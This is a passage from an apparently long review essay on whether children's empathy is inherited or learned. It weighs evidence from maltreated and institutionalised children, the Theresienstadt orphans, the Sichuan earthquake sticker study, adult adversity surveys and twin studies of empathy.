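| Understanding beliefs (0–100) | 55.6 | 53.5 |
| Understanding what others see (0–100) | 67.1 | 69.7 |
| Helping, consoling and sharing | 10.4 | 13.2 |
| Aggression | 5.8 | 1.8 |

The maltreated children had a specific difficulty understanding feelings. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average maltreated child did worse on this than about four-fifths of the other children. But maltreated children were just as good at working out what other people believed, so slowness or inattention alone can't explain their low scores on the feelings test. However, Berzenski and Yates (2022), in *The development of empathy in child maltreatment contexts*, cite a review in which maltreated children also did consistently worse than others on tests of false belief.

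Poor understanding of feelings explains only part of the difference in behaviour. On average, the maltreated children did 2.8 fewer kind things than the others. When Cigala and Mori accounted for all three kinds of perspective taking, along with age, sex and siblings, the gap shrank to 2.1. Some of the children may have understood that a classmate was sad but not wanted to help, or not dared to.

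The researchers then gave the maltreated children nine sessions of stories, drawing, acting and discussion to help them see other people's points of view. Their average score for understanding feelings rose to 63, higher than the untrained children from ordinary families had scored. They also shared and helped more, and attacked other children less. The study had no untrained group of maltreated children for comparison, so practice at the tests, growing older or the attention of friendly adults could explain the improvement.

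Consoling barely changed, with the children averaging 0.81 acts before the training and 0.84 after it. Perhaps they had learned to recognise sadness without coming to care more about it. But consoling was so rare that a modest increase would have been hard to detect, and the observers could see it only when a classmate was upset.

The first of those averages also shows that maltreated children do comfort others. It amounts to about 35 acts by 43 children, who approached sad friends or gave them toys. Main and George's toddlers did not behave this way, but the Italian children had suffered neglect or seen violence and had not necessarily been beaten. They had also lived in the communities for a year and a half on average, and staff there may have comforted them.

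### Violence and neglect may have different effects

Berzenski and Yates followed a community sample of 250 American children and compared the effects of four kinds of maltreatment before age six. Caregivers rated the children's empathy at six and eight. The researchers expected every kind of maltreatment to predict lower empathy at eight, once they had controlled for empathy at six.

Emotional abuse and neglect predicted lower empathy, but physical abuse and witnessing violence between caregivers predicted higher empathy. All the effects were small. For example, a neglect score one standard deviation higher was associated with an empathy score about a seventh of a standard deviation lower.

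A child whose father becomes violent has good reason to watch other people's moods closely. He may notice sadness sooner than other children, and a caregiver could easily mistake his watchfulness for empathy. If his mother hits him, he may try to soothe her so that she won't do it again. Either response could come from fear, without any concern for the other person.

Another finding doesn't fit the vigilance explanation very well. The researchers asked children to complete stories about families, and rated how negatively the children portrayed mothers. The link between physical abuse and higher empathy was weaker among children who portrayed mothers more negatively. If the apparent empathy were only vigilance, children who saw mothers as threatening should have shown more of it. But caregivers, nearly all of them mothers, rated the empathy, so a child who disliked his mother may just have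 been less affectionate towards her and got a lower score.

The contrast with Main and George's toddlers is hard to resolve. Those toddlers came from known abuse cases, while Berzenski and Yates recruited families through childcare centres and probably found milder abuse. Children who are frightened by crying at age one may also learn to prevent it by age eight. Until someone observes physically abused children at both ages, we won't know whether abuse increases their concern or only their attentiveness.

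Newer studies have often relied on questionnaires and older participants. Sun, Xue and colleagues (*Beyond the cities*, 2026) surveyed 547 teenagers in rural China and linked childhood maltreatment to poorer school results, partly through lower empathy and less prosocial behaviour. But the teenagers answered all the questions on one occasion, so those who felt unhappy that day may have described both their childhoods and themselves more negatively.

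Their empathy questionnaire measured personal distress as well as concern, which could be misleading because maltreatment may increase distress and reduce concern. Benz, Dimitroff and colleagues (2023), in *Increased empathic distress in adults is associated with higher levels of childhood maltreatment*, found that adults who recalled more maltreatment reported more distress at other people's suffering. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How do childhood abuse and neglect affect prosocial behavior?*, note that earlier researchers had found different effects of abuse and neglect on prosocial behaviour.

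### Poverty, difficult babies and inherited temperament

Abused children differ from other children in many ways besides the abuse. In *Social Behavior of Maltreated Children*, Schaeffer and Lewis (1990) illustrate how much this can matter with a 1977 study by Elmer. It compared abused children with children who had been in accidents and children who had suffered neither, matching them for age, sex, race and social class. The abused children differed only in weight and some measures of impulsivity, and on each measure they differed from only one of the other groups. Many children in all three groups were doing badly, and 70 per cent of all the children had speech problems. Elmer concluded that poverty might harm a child's development as much as abuse does.

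Cigala and Mori compared maltreated children with children from middle-class families, which is a serious problem because the two groups differed in more than maltreatment. Some of the mothers in the communities were poor, recovering from addiction or seeking asylum. Their children had also lost their homes, and many rarely or never saw their fathers. Any of these experiences might make a child more aggressive. Main and George's study is much better in this respect, because both groups of toddlers were poor and their families were under similar stress.

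Children may also differ before any abuse begins. Schaeffer and Lewis report that 22 to 30 per cent of maltreated children were born prematurely, compared with 7 or 8 per cent of all children. Premature babies tend to cry more and are harder to feed, and irritable babies in general are more likely to be abused. An irritable baby might grow into a toddler who can't stand other children's crying, whether or not his parents hit him. The temperament that researchers attribute to the abuse would then be partly a cause of it, though this would not excuse his parents.

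Berzenski and Yates point out that maltreating parents may have little empathy themselves and could pass this on through their genes as well as by example.

### Fear that could hide concern

A frightened child may be concerned for someone but unable to show it. In 1979 George and Main observed ten abused toddlers and ten from other families under stress, some of whom may also have been in their later study. When a caregiver made a friendly approach, the abused toddlers were much less likely to come to her. Those who did tended to come from the side or from behind, or to turn round and walk backwards towards her. The abused toddlers also avoided friendly children, or combined moving towards them with moving away.

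A toddler who backs towards a kind adult seems to both want and fear contact. He might feel the same conflict about a crying child. This would explain why some of the toddlers Main and George studied mixed patting with hitting, and why some of the preschoolers on the playground withdrew.

But when a child shows no concern for others, anyone who believes that concern is inherited can claim it is present but hidden. That claim needs its own evidence, such as a child who begins to comfort others soon after he becomes safe, before anyone has had time to teach him. Cigala and Mori's study does not provide this evidence, because nobody counted how often the children consoled others when they first arrived.

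### What a damaged response can tell us

Even if abuse does destroy a child's concern for others, that wouldn't show that other children learn their concern from kind parents. Babies born with dense cataracts never see well if surgeons remove the cataracts too late, because vision needs light early in life to develop normally. But nobody thinks that ordinary children learn to see because their parents reward them for it. Children who grow up without books can't read either, and reading does have to be taught. So we can't tell from the effects of abuse whether concern for others develops as vision does or has to be taught, as reading does.

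This is the reverse of Lehrman's objection to the songbird experiments. If a bird raised alone doesn't sing, it missed an experience it needed, but that experience might teach the song or only allow an inherited ability to develop.

Abuse is also harder to interpret than isolation, because an abused child has not only gone without kindness but also repeatedly experienced what happens when people cry. Those experiences could override a concern for others that he inherited or one that he learned as a baby. The associative account predicted that fear or anger would displace comfort in such children, and the toddlers in Main and George's study fit that prediction closely. Their behavior doesn't rule out the social-drive account, under which concern can become weaker or misdirected.

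Comparing neglect with violence could help to separate the effects of too little kindness from those of cruelty. If children's concern for others depends on having been comforted themselves, neglect should do the most harm to it, even in homes without violence. If children have this concern but fear interferes with it, violence should do the most harm. Berzenski and Yates's results favour the first possibility and Main and George's favour the second, but neither study distinguishes caring about other people from watching them closely.

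Hepach's pupil experiments suggest a better way to look for concern that abused toddlers may not show. An abused toddler could sit beside an adult he trusts and watch a film of a crying child. In one version, somebody comforts her; in another, the sound cuts out while she visibly goes on crying; in a third, the crying continues. If the toddler only wants the noise to stop, his pupils should narrow as much when the sound cuts out as when somebody comforts her. If they narrow much more when somebody comforts her, he probably wants her to feel better, even if he would have responded to her crying on the playground by hitting her.

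## Empathy after deprivation, war and disaster

Orphans in an institution may have gone without kindness, because nobody had time for them, but without suffering the cruelty that makes evidence from abused children so hard to interpret. If these orphans still care about each other, that may suggest that nobody has to teach concern for others. People often cite the case of six small children from a concentration camp as support for this conclusion.

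### Six orphans from Theresienstadt

In October 1945 three boys and three girls, about three years old, arrived at Bulldogs Bank, a country house in Sussex. The psychoanalyst Anna Freud oversaw their care, and the sisters Sophie and Gertrud Dann looked after them. *An Experiment in Group Upbringing* (Freud and Dann, 1951) describes the year the children spent there.

The Nazis had deported and killed the children's parents. The Therapeutic Care Journal's *‘An Experiment in Group Upbringing’ by Anna Freud and Sophie Dann*, a summary of the study, recounts that the children passed from one refuge to another and reached the Theresienstadt camp when they were between six months and a year old. They spent the next two to three years in its ward for motherless children, where other prisoners cared for them. They had no toys, and their only outdoor space was a bare yard. Martha Wenger, who had worked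 on the ward, later wrote that it was so short of staff that the adults had no time to play with the children, according to 45 Aid Society's *Bulldogs Bank*.

At Bulldogs Bank the children destroyed all the toys and damaged the furniture. They ignored the staff unless they needed something, and when they were angry they hit, bit and spat at them.

The children treated each other quite differently. Freud and Dann wrote that they cared greatly for one another and "not at all for anybody or anything else". They became upset if anyone separated them even for a few moments. If one girl didn't want to go for a walk, the others wouldn't go without her. On outings they carried coats for each other and made sure everyone was safe. They also insisted that everyone get the same, and even refused different treatments for different ailments. They shouted at each other a good deal and treated one girl,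 whom Freud and Dann call Leah, somewhat worse than the rest, but they turned on any adult who tried to interfere.

The children gradually accepted the staff. By November they were insisting that the adults take turns and share too, and early in 1946 they began to help the adults and to ask where absent staff were. The adults never became as important to the children as the children were to one another.

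### Who could have taught them?

These children had no parents to praise them for sharing and no family in which to watch people comfort each other. The adults on the ward had no time to play, so they can't have had much time to reward kindness. If concern for others comes from such rewards, the children should have had very little of it, so the case looks like evidence for inborn sympathy.

On a ward with too few adults, the six children's most dependable company was each other. If a boy usually felt a little safer when a particular girl was near, he would have learned to value her presence and anything that kept her near and content. Children can also reward and punish each other directly, for example by smiling at a child who hands over a spoon or fighting one who won't. Nobody recorded how the six treated each other on the ward, so this is a guess, but it explains why they cared only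 for each other, which a general sympathy for people would not.

A defender of the social-drive account could say that humans inherit a disposition to care mainly about familiar people, or that the children felt some concern for the staff but were too frightened to show it. The second suggestion fits the fact that the children came to include the staff in their concern after only a few weeks. But the staff had fed them during those weeks, and had put sugar on their food to get them to eat, so reinforcement theory can also readily explain why the children came to value them.

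It would have helped to know how the six treated an unfamiliar child who was crying. If they had comforted her as readily as they comforted each other, their concern could not have depended on their attachment to one another.

Adults had also given the children some care. Prisoners kept them alive through infancy, and after the liberation they were well looked after in a Czech castle and then stayed at a reception camp in Windermere. One of them, whom Freud and Dann call Ruth, had been close to Martha Wenger, and she was the one who became envious and competitive. We might expect her to have been the most considerate if the children had learned consideration from the affection of adults. Freud and Dann thought that attachment to an adult could disturb a child's relationships with other children. One girl's case can't establish that, but her behaviour makes Wenger an unlikely source of the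 group's kindness.

There are other reasons not to rely heavily on this case. The people who described the children also looked after them, and had no comparison group. The case is famous because it is surprising, and orphans who ignored each other would probably have attracted less attention. Babies who survive a camp are also not typical of the babies sent there, because somebody must have made an effort to keep them alive. The details are open to question too, since a reader who claims to have been one of the six commented under The Therapeutic Care Journal's summary that it contains many mistakes, without specifying them.

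*Osudy deprivovaných dětí*, a Czech article that follows the group into adulthood, concludes that people can adapt well even after severe deprivation in childhood. But children who recover may have had good experiences after the bad ones, so their recovery doesn't show where concern for others comes from either.

### Drawing names from a hat in Bucharest

In 2001, the Bucharest Early Intervention Project began to study 136 children aged between 6 and 31 months who lived in six institutions in Romania. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers drew names from a hat to divide the children into two groups. Half went to foster families whom the project had found and trained, and the other half stayed in institutional care. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had similar genes, temperaments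 and early experiences on average. Comparing them could therefore show what more care did for the children, which studying a single group could not.

Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, followed up 95 of these children when they were nearly 13, along with 50 who had never lived in an institution. They measured callous-unemotional traits, a stable pattern of low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion. Children who had lived in institutions had more of these traits than those who had not. Among the boys, those who had gone to foster families had fewer than those who had stayed in institutions.

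The result is less clear for boys and girls together. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023), a review of such studies, reports that the fostered and unfostered groups did not differ reliably in their average scores. But children who had stayed in institutional care were 7.2 times more likely to score more than two standard deviations above the sample's average. If scores follow a bell curve, only two or three children in 100 score that high, so this figure probably depends on a handful of children.

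Caregivers provided the scores, which may also have affected the comparison. A foster mother who has raised a boy since he was two may see kindness in him that a busy worker in an institution would miss. But the trial could also have underestimated the benefit of a family, because the project let the other children leave their institutions, and many did.

The researchers also examined which aspects of foster care explained its effect on callous-unemotional traits. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they had filmed the children with their caregivers at 30 and 42 months and rated each caregiver's warmth and response to the child's distress. Among boys, the caregiver's response to distress helped to account for the effect, but warmth did not.

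This result is hard to explain by reinforcement alone. A woman who comes when a boy cries is rewarding him for crying, not for caring about anyone else. Her comforting might make him value people in general, but her affection at other times should do the same. The associative account fits better, because a boy who is often comforted when he is miserable can learn to connect misery with comforting. The social-drive account can also explain the result if an inherited concern for others needs responsive care to develop, as vision needs light. However, drawing names from a hat did not determine which caregivers would be responsive. Boys who were easy to soothe may have received better responses and may have become less callous for some other reason.

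Growing up in an institution may also make it harder for children to learn in general. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* studied the same children and linked early deprivation to poorer associative learning, and poorer learning to depression and social problems. A child who leaves an institution with little concern for others may therefore have had trouble learning from whatever kindness they received.

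### Romanian children adopted in England

Another study followed 165 children adopted from Romania into UK families before they were three and a half, and 52 children adopted within the UK as young babies. All but 21 of the Romanian children had lived in institutions.

For *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees* (2012), Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter sent questionnaires to the families when the children were about 15. If children become callous because nobody rewards them for kindness, more time in an institution should make them more callous. The fifth of teenagers whose parents rated them most callous did not differ reliably from the rest in how long they had spent in institutions. But the difference was close to statistically significant, and with so few teenagers the researchers could easily have missed a real one. They also measured the effects of the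 children's first few years only after the children had lived with families for more than a decade.

Children who had been deprived for similarly long periods later differed in their concern for others. Pasalich and colleagues describe a follow-up, at about age 23, of adoptees who had spent more than six months in institutions. Those who were overfamiliar with strangers had more callous-unemotional traits than those who were not.

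Some of the callousness may also have been superficial. Of the 22 teenagers whom parents rated most callous and who had a psychiatric assessment, 19 did not have conduct disorder, a pattern of seriously aggressive or rule-breaking behaviour. Kumsta and colleagues suggest that good adoptive families may have prevented it, or that deprivation may produce a different kind of callousness from the kind other researchers have studied. The second suggestion would fit a theory described by Pasalich and colleagues, that some children who seem unemotional may be easily upset but have learned to switch off their feelings to cope. If that is true of these adoptees, they may still have developed concern for others. But their parents' questionnaire answers can't show whether a teenager is suppressing concern or has none.

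### Stickers before and after an earthquake

None of these studies measured the children's concern before the deprivation began. Psychologists had a rare chance to compare children's generosity before and after an earthquake.

In 2008 a team was studying sharing among poor children in two rural schools in Sichuan, China. Time's *How Disasters and Trauma Can Affect Children's Empathy* describes the procedure. Thirty six-year-olds and 30 nine-year-olds each chose their ten favourite stickers from 100 and could then put some in an envelope for a classmate who was not taking part. The researcher wore a blindfold so that the children would think nobody knew how many they had given.

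Then an earthquake killed about 87,000 people in the region. A month later, the researchers repeated the test with 60 other children of the same ages from the same schools. Of these children, 95 per cent were homeless, nearly 2 per cent had lost an immediate family member, and 8 per cent had injured relatives. Three years later, the researchers tested another 60 children. *Experiencing a Natural Disaster Alters Children's Altruistic Giving* (Li and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

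| Average number of stickers given away | Six-year-olds | Nine-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the earthquake | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| One month after | About 0.5 | About 4 |
| Three years after | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |

Among the nine-year-olds tested soon after the earthquake, the more empathic children gave away more stickers. Jean Decety, one of the researchers, thinks that children of this age can control their own upset well enough to attend to someone else's, while six-year-olds under great stress cannot. In the terms used here, the older children would have felt more sympathy and the younger ones more personal distress. His explanation is plausible, but the sticker test doesn't measure either feeling. A six-year-old who has lost all his toys may want to keep his stickers, while an older child may better understand that his classmate has also lost everything. The older child may also have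 spent the month watching adults share food and praise children who did the same.

A second experiment casts doubt on the idea that suffering itself made the older children generous. Three years after the earthquake, the researchers tested about 250 children aged six to nine, roughly half from unaffected areas. Before the sticker test, some saw pictures of earthquake damage and others saw neutral scenes. The damage pictures made nine-year-olds more generous, whether or not the children came from the earthquake area, but had no effect on six-year-olds. Older children seem to give more when reminded that people are in trouble, even if they have never been in that trouble themselves.

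The baseline makes this study much more informative than a survey taken only after a disaster. Without it, researchers who visited the schools in June 2008 would have found that nine-year-olds gave about eight times as much as six-year-olds, and might have thought this was normal for their ages. But each test involved different children, so the study can't show how any particular child changed. It also provides little evidence about whether concern is innate, because nine-year-olds have had years of rewards for sharing, and the earthquake may only have given them a stronger reason to do what they had already learned.

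Later research suggests that the effect of a disaster on adults also depends on age. In *Heterogenous effects of the Great East Japan earthquake on prosociality of people*, Sawada, Ashida and Iwasaki (2023) studied two communities hit by the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Their measures of prosocial behaviour included whether people sent New Year's cards. Damage was associated with more prosocial behaviour in younger groups and less in older ones. In Sichuan, the older children gave more, so the pattern there does not simply continue into adulthood. Neither country's results support a general rule that suffering makes people kinder.

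### Altruism born of suffering

Psychologists have found many people who become more helpful after suffering. In *Altruism Born of Suffering*, Staub and Vollhardt (2008) asked how victims of violence and other trauma come to care about others instead of turning against them. Most earlier work had traced helpfulness to good experiences and aggression to bad ones. In a separate review, *Altruism born of suffering and prosocial behavior following adverse life events*, Vollhardt proposed that suffering can strengthen people's motivation to help others who are badly off, including people outside their own group.

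Suffering could make people more compassionate in several ways. People who have been through a hardship may find it easier to imagine what it is like for someone else. Benz and colleagues cite evidence that victims of sexual assault feel more empathy for others who have endured something similar. Suffering might also make the boundary between one's own group and other groups seem less important. In *Inclusive altruism born of suffering*, Vollhardt and Staub (2011) found evidence for both ideas. Empathy and a weaker preference for one's own group helped to explain the link between adversity and willingness to help disadvantaged outsiders, but personal distress did not. The British Psychological Society (2016) reports another explanation, that compassion might be a way of coping because people who help others build relationships they can rely on later.

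None of these mechanisms requires people to inherit sympathy. The first is close to Heyes's proposal, since someone who has felt a particular kind of pain has had the chance to associate it with its signs. Rats and mice are also more likely to freeze when another animal gets a shock if they have had shocks themselves. Altruism born of suffering supports the associative account if suffering increases sympathy by creating such associations, but is compatible with the social-drive account if suffering only makes people pay more attention to a concern they already had.

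In *Mental Disorder, Altruism, and Empathy*, Park, Sawada and colleagues (2025) studied middle-school students in Sichuan after the earthquake. Students near a classmate with a mental disorder behaved more altruistically, which the researchers attribute largely to empathy among students who had been through similar trauma. Schools had assigned students to classes at random and seated them by height, so the result can't come from kinder students choosing to sit with someone who was struggling.

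### Did sympathy rise, or only distress?

Most evidence on adversity comes from surveys of adults. They often use a questionnaire that scores empathic concern, or sympathy, separately from personal distress.

In *Suffering and Compassion*, Lim and DeSteno (2016) found, both online and in the laboratory, that people who had been through more severe adversity were more empathic and compassionate, and that their compassion was linked to helping. Lim (2024), in *Investigating the role of adversity and benevolence beliefs in predicting prosocial behaviour*, specifies that both empathic concern and perspective taking were higher. Greenberg and colleagues (2018) reported that adults who had experienced at least one traumatic event in childhood were more empathic than those who had not. Benz and colleagues point out that only 21 per cent of the participants reported no trauma, which weakens the comparison.

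In a survey of 228 adults by Benz and colleagues, personal distress was the only aspect of empathy that increased with childhood maltreatment, though the researchers had expected every aspect to increase. Recalled emotional abuse had a correlation of 0.43 with personal distress and almost exactly zero with empathic concern.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,569 Chinese students and measured emotional abuse and emotional neglect separately. Students who recalled more abuse reported more personal distress, but neither more nor less empathic concern. Those who recalled more neglect reported slightly less empathic concern and slightly more distress, and were less prosocial. These links were weak, and neglect accounted for about 1 per cent of the differences between students in empathic concern.

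| Survey | Adversity | Sympathy | Personal distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and DeSteno | Hardship over a lifetime | Higher | No rise reported |
| Greenberg and colleagues | Any childhood trauma | Higher empathy in general | Not separated in Benz and colleagues' account |
| Benz and colleagues | Childhood abuse and neglect | No different | Higher |
| Chen and colleagues | Emotional abuse | No different | Higher |
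| Chen and colleagues | Emotional neglect | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |

The kind of adversity may explain some of the disagreement. Lifetime hardship includes bereavement and illness, after which friends and relatives often offer comfort. Neglected children, by definition, get less comfort. Suffering might therefore increase sympathy only when someone else responds to it. This would fit the Bucharest finding that a caregiver's response to distress mattered, but none of these surveys tested this explanation.

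Lim and DeSteno have since suggested that guilt helps to connect adversity with compassion. In a study described by the British Psychological Society, 127 American adults recorded their emotions daily for three weeks and tended to feel more compassion on days when they felt more guilt. People who have survived something that hurt others may feel guilty, and helping may relieve the guilt. If so, their compassion depends partly on a complicated moral emotion that they must have acquired before or during the adversity, and we can learn little from it about how infants begin to care.

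### Who answers, and what they remember

People who answer a survey about their suffering may differ from people who suffered just as much but don't answer. Suppose that half of all people are sympathetic, whether or not they have suffered. Researchers survey 100 people with terrible childhoods, and 20 of the 50 sympathetic people answer but only 10 of the other 50 do. Two-thirds of those who answer are then sympathetic. If sympathetic people with happy childhoods are no more likely to answer than unsympathetic ones, only half of the respondents in that group will be sympathetic. The survey will seem to show that suffering creates sympathy, even though it has no effect in this example.

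Selection can also distort results in other ways. Benz and colleagues recruited some participants from online trauma forums and others from a university's volunteer list. The forum users probably had worse childhoods and more distress than the volunteers, so combining the groups could produce a correlation between childhood adversity and distress even if neither group showed one. Chen and colleagues surveyed university students and excluded those with severe mental illness. Their sample left out anyone whom neglect had harmed badly enough to keep them out of university.

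Participants may also misremember their childhoods. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that someone who is easily upset may remember an ordinary telling-off as abuse. A sympathetic person might instead excuse her parents and report less neglect than she experienced. Participants rate their own sympathy too, and people who think of themselves as survivors may like to believe that suffering has made them kinder. In Benz and colleagues' study, participants could donate part of their payment to charity, and the amount they gave was not reliably related to any of their empathy scores.

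Finally, these surveys have no measurements from before the adversity, so sympathy may have caused some of the adversity people reported. A sympathetic child may grow into an adult who takes on sick relatives and troubled friends, and so has more hardship to report. To test this, researchers would have to measure concern in a large group of children and record who later suffered misfortunes they could not have caused.

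### How little care is enough?

The remaining argument for inborn sympathy is that empathy sometimes develops in terrible conditions. This counts against the idea that parents must deliberately train children to be kind, because the children from Theresienstadt had no parents and very little attention from other adults. It counts much less against reinforcement in general, because habits built on occasional reward can last a long time and children can get rewards from each other.

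How strongly this case supports inherited social drives depends on how much care and company the children had. Some invented numbers illustrate this. If children had a little adult care and the constant company of other children, reinforcement alone might produce children like these half the time, and inherited drives three-quarters of the time. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should then be only 60 per cent confident in inherited drives after hearing about the case. If the children had grown up without any care or company, reinforcement might produce such concern only one time in 20, and the same person should be 94 per cent confident. No case can provide this stronger evidence, because a baby whom nobody fed or kept warm would die before it was old enough to show concern for others.

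## Twins, adopted children and children with little guilt or empathy

Researchers can also compare children who share more or fewer genes. If identical twins are more alike in their concern for others than fraternal twins are, their genes may be the reason. Adopted children allow another comparison, because they get their genes from one set of parents and are praised and scolded by another.

### How twin studies separate genes from upbringing

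Identical twins inherit the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers score each twin on a trait and calculate the correlation between the twins' scores. A correlation of 0 means that one twin's score does not help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other's exactly.

Formulas named after the Scottish geneticist Douglas Falconer use these correlations to divide the differences between children into three shares. The genetic share is the trait's heritability. The shared environment is anything that makes children in the same family alike, such as their parents' income. The non-shared environment is anything that affects only one child, which *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour* illustrates with an illness or a chance friendship. Measurement errors also count as non-shared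 environment, because they make twins' scores differ.

Identical twins resemble each other because of all their genes and their shared environment. Fraternal twins have the same shared environment but only half the genetic resemblance. The gap between the two correlations therefore reflects half of the genetic share, and doubling it gives the whole:

genetic share = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

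shared-environment share = identical correlation − genetic share

non-shared share = 1 − identical correlation

Suppose the correlation is 0.50 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins. The genetic share is twice the difference between them, or 40 per cent. The shared environment accounts for 0.50 − 0.40, or 10 per cent, and everything else for the remaining 50 per cent.

The method assumes that fraternal twins' environments are as similar as identical twins' environments. If people treat identical twins more alike just because they look alike, the formula counts the effect as genetic. Because the formula doubles the gap between the two correlations, it also doubles this error. If 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation in the example came from more similar treatment, the true genetic share would be 30 per cent instead of 40. Parents may also treat identical twins alike because the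 twins behave alike, as *Parental differential treatment and symptoms of child psychopathology* points out. Genes would then have started the process, but the parents' treatment would still be part of it.

The formulas also assume that the effects of different genes add up, and that parents are no more similar to each other than strangers. If kind people tend to marry each other, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formulas underestimate heritability.

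Finally, twins may not be typical children. *Twins and their singleton siblings differ in language, cognition, and social-emotional development* (Wood, Brown and von Stumm, 2026) compared 851 pairs of British twins with their younger siblings at the same ages. The twins were behind in all three areas between the ages of two and seven, though by seven they had overtaken their siblings in language. But twins differed from one another about as much as other children did, and twin studies depend on those differences, not on the average.

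### Toddler twins watching someone get hurt

Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues (2008), in *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy*, used the pretend-injury method with 409 pairs of twins in Colorado. They tested the twins at 14, 20, 24 and 36 months. At each age, the mother and an examiner both pretended to hurt themselves, once at home and once in the laboratory, while the other twin was out of the room. Different observers scored the two twins for concern and for attempts to find out what was wrong, so that one twin's reaction would not affect the other's score.

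The correlations in the table are averages across the four measures (concern and inquiry, each towards the mother and the examiner). The shares are estimates for what the four measures have in common, which the researchers interpret as a general disposition to empathy.

| Age | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genetic share | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
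| 14 months | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0% | 69% | 31% |
| 20 months | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| 24 months | 0.35 | 0.22 | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| 36 months | 0.33 | 0.19 | 47% | 0% | 53% |

At 36 months, Falconer's formulas would give a lower genetic share, 28 per cent, because each separate measure contains more error than the common disposition. The estimates are also very imprecise. At 24 months, the data were compatible with any genetic share from zero to 74 per cent.

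Still, it is fairly clear that genes mattered more as the twins grew older. At 14 months, identical twins were about as similar to each other as fraternal twins were, but by age three only genes seemed to make twins alike. The early result might mean that parents strongly influence how infants react to another person's pain. It might also reflect the test, since a mother who pretended convincingly to be hurt would have drawn more concern from both twins, and this would have counted as shared environment in the model.

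The later rise in heritability fits the social-drive account if an inherited reaction to distress matures during the second year. But children could get the highest score for inquiry by asking questions such as "Did you pinch it?", so heritable differences in learning to talk may have affected the scores more as the children grew. Shyness is another possible explanation. Apart from their effect on the common disposition, genes mainly affected how children responded to the examiner, and Knafo and colleagues note that inhibited children show less empathy towards an unfamiliar adult. Twins were not very similar in concern alone at age three, with correlations for concern towards the mother of 0.18 for identical twins and 0.13 for fraternal twins.

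Differences in helping were even less heritable, with genes accounting for 0 to 24 per cent of them, depending on age. Children who showed more empathy also tended to help more, but this was largely due to influences that twins did not share. Even between identical twins, the more concerned one was more likely to help. That twin may have had an experience the other missed, or may just have been less tired that week.

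### Empathy and DNA

Later twin studies suggest that genes matter more for sharing feelings than for understanding them. In *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy*, Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2020) combined the results of twin studies and estimated heritability at 48 per cent for emotional empathy and 27 per cent for cognitive empathy. Families also influenced people's scores on tests of understanding emotions. In *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019) found that seven-year-old identical twins in one Israeli sample were no more alike than fraternal twins at recognising emotions in faces and voices.

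Researchers can also estimate heritability without twins, by checking whether unrelated people with more similar DNA have more similar scores. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* (Warrier, Toro and colleagues, 2018) did this with 46,861 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe who filled in an empathy questionnaire. Common genetic variants accounted for 11 per cent of the differences in their scores. No single variant passed the threshold for a reliable finding, and even the strongest candidates each explained less than 0.02 per cent of the differences.

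These figures are much lower than the twin estimates, partly because this method misses rare variants and perhaps also because twin studies exaggerate heritability. For children the DNA figures are lower still. Ridker, Plomin and colleagues combined 491,246 ratings of 73,321 people aged 2 to 29 and found that common variants accounted for 2 to 7 per cent of the differences in low prosocial behaviour and trouble with peers.

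Empathy as measured by questionnaires also shares many of its genetic influences with extraversion; Warrier and colleagues found a genetic correlation of 0.45. The reinforcement-only and associative accounts predict that twins will resemble each other in empathy only through such general traits. Temperament is partly genetic even in early childhood. According to *Genetic influences on early temperament*, a summary of research published in 2026, common genetic variants accounted for 15 per cent of the differences in toddlers' shyness but only 3 per cent in their sociability. If the genes that affect empathy mostly make children bolder or more talkative, their effect on empathy is little evidence that humans inherit a concern for others.

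### What heritability leaves out

A reaction to other people's pain, like having ten fingers, could be innate and still have a heritability of zero if all children inherited it equally. So the estimate of 0 per cent at 14 months does not mean that infants learn to be concerned.

A heritable difference can also depend entirely on learning. If Heyes is right, babies learn to be upset by crying because they hear themselves cry, and babies who inherit poor hearing would learn this more slowly. Identical twins would usually both hear well or both hear badly, so a twin study would find that contagious crying was heritable, even though no baby had inherited a reaction to crying.

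Heritability also changes with the environment. Suppose genes account for 40 units of the variation in concern and environments for 60, which makes heritability 40 per cent. If parents became more alike in how they treated their children and the environmental variation halved to 30 units, heritability would rise to 40 out of 70, or 57 per cent, without any change in the children's genes.

A high or low heritability estimate from twin studies therefore can't show which of the four accounts is right. It would be more useful to find children who inherit a weak response to distress but are otherwise ordinary. Some psychologists think callous-unemotional children nearly fit this description.

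### Callous-unemotional children

Many children who steal, bully and fight are quick-tempered and feel bad afterwards. Children with callous-unemotional traits are more likely to hurt someone calmly to get something they want, and they show little guilt. Psychiatrists use these traits to identify a subgroup of young people with conduct disorder whose antisocial behaviour tends to be severe and persistent. According to *Maternal psychopathic traits prospectively predict youth callous-unemotional traits* (2026), recent research put this subgroup at about 19 per cent of young people with the disorder. The traits are a risk factor for adult psychopathy, but having them does not make a child a psychopath, and many children with these traits change.

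In a study published in 2005, Essi Viding and her colleagues used teachers' ratings of seven-year-old British twins to investigate why some children were *extremely* callous. They used a version of the twin method designed for extremes, selecting the children with very high scores and then looking at their twins' scores. If, for example, the selected children scored 2 standard deviations above average, their identical twins 1.4 and their fraternal twins 0.8, the identical twins would have kept 70 per cent of the elevation and the fraternal twins 40 per cent. Doubling the difference, as in Falconer's formula, would give a heritability of 60 per cent.

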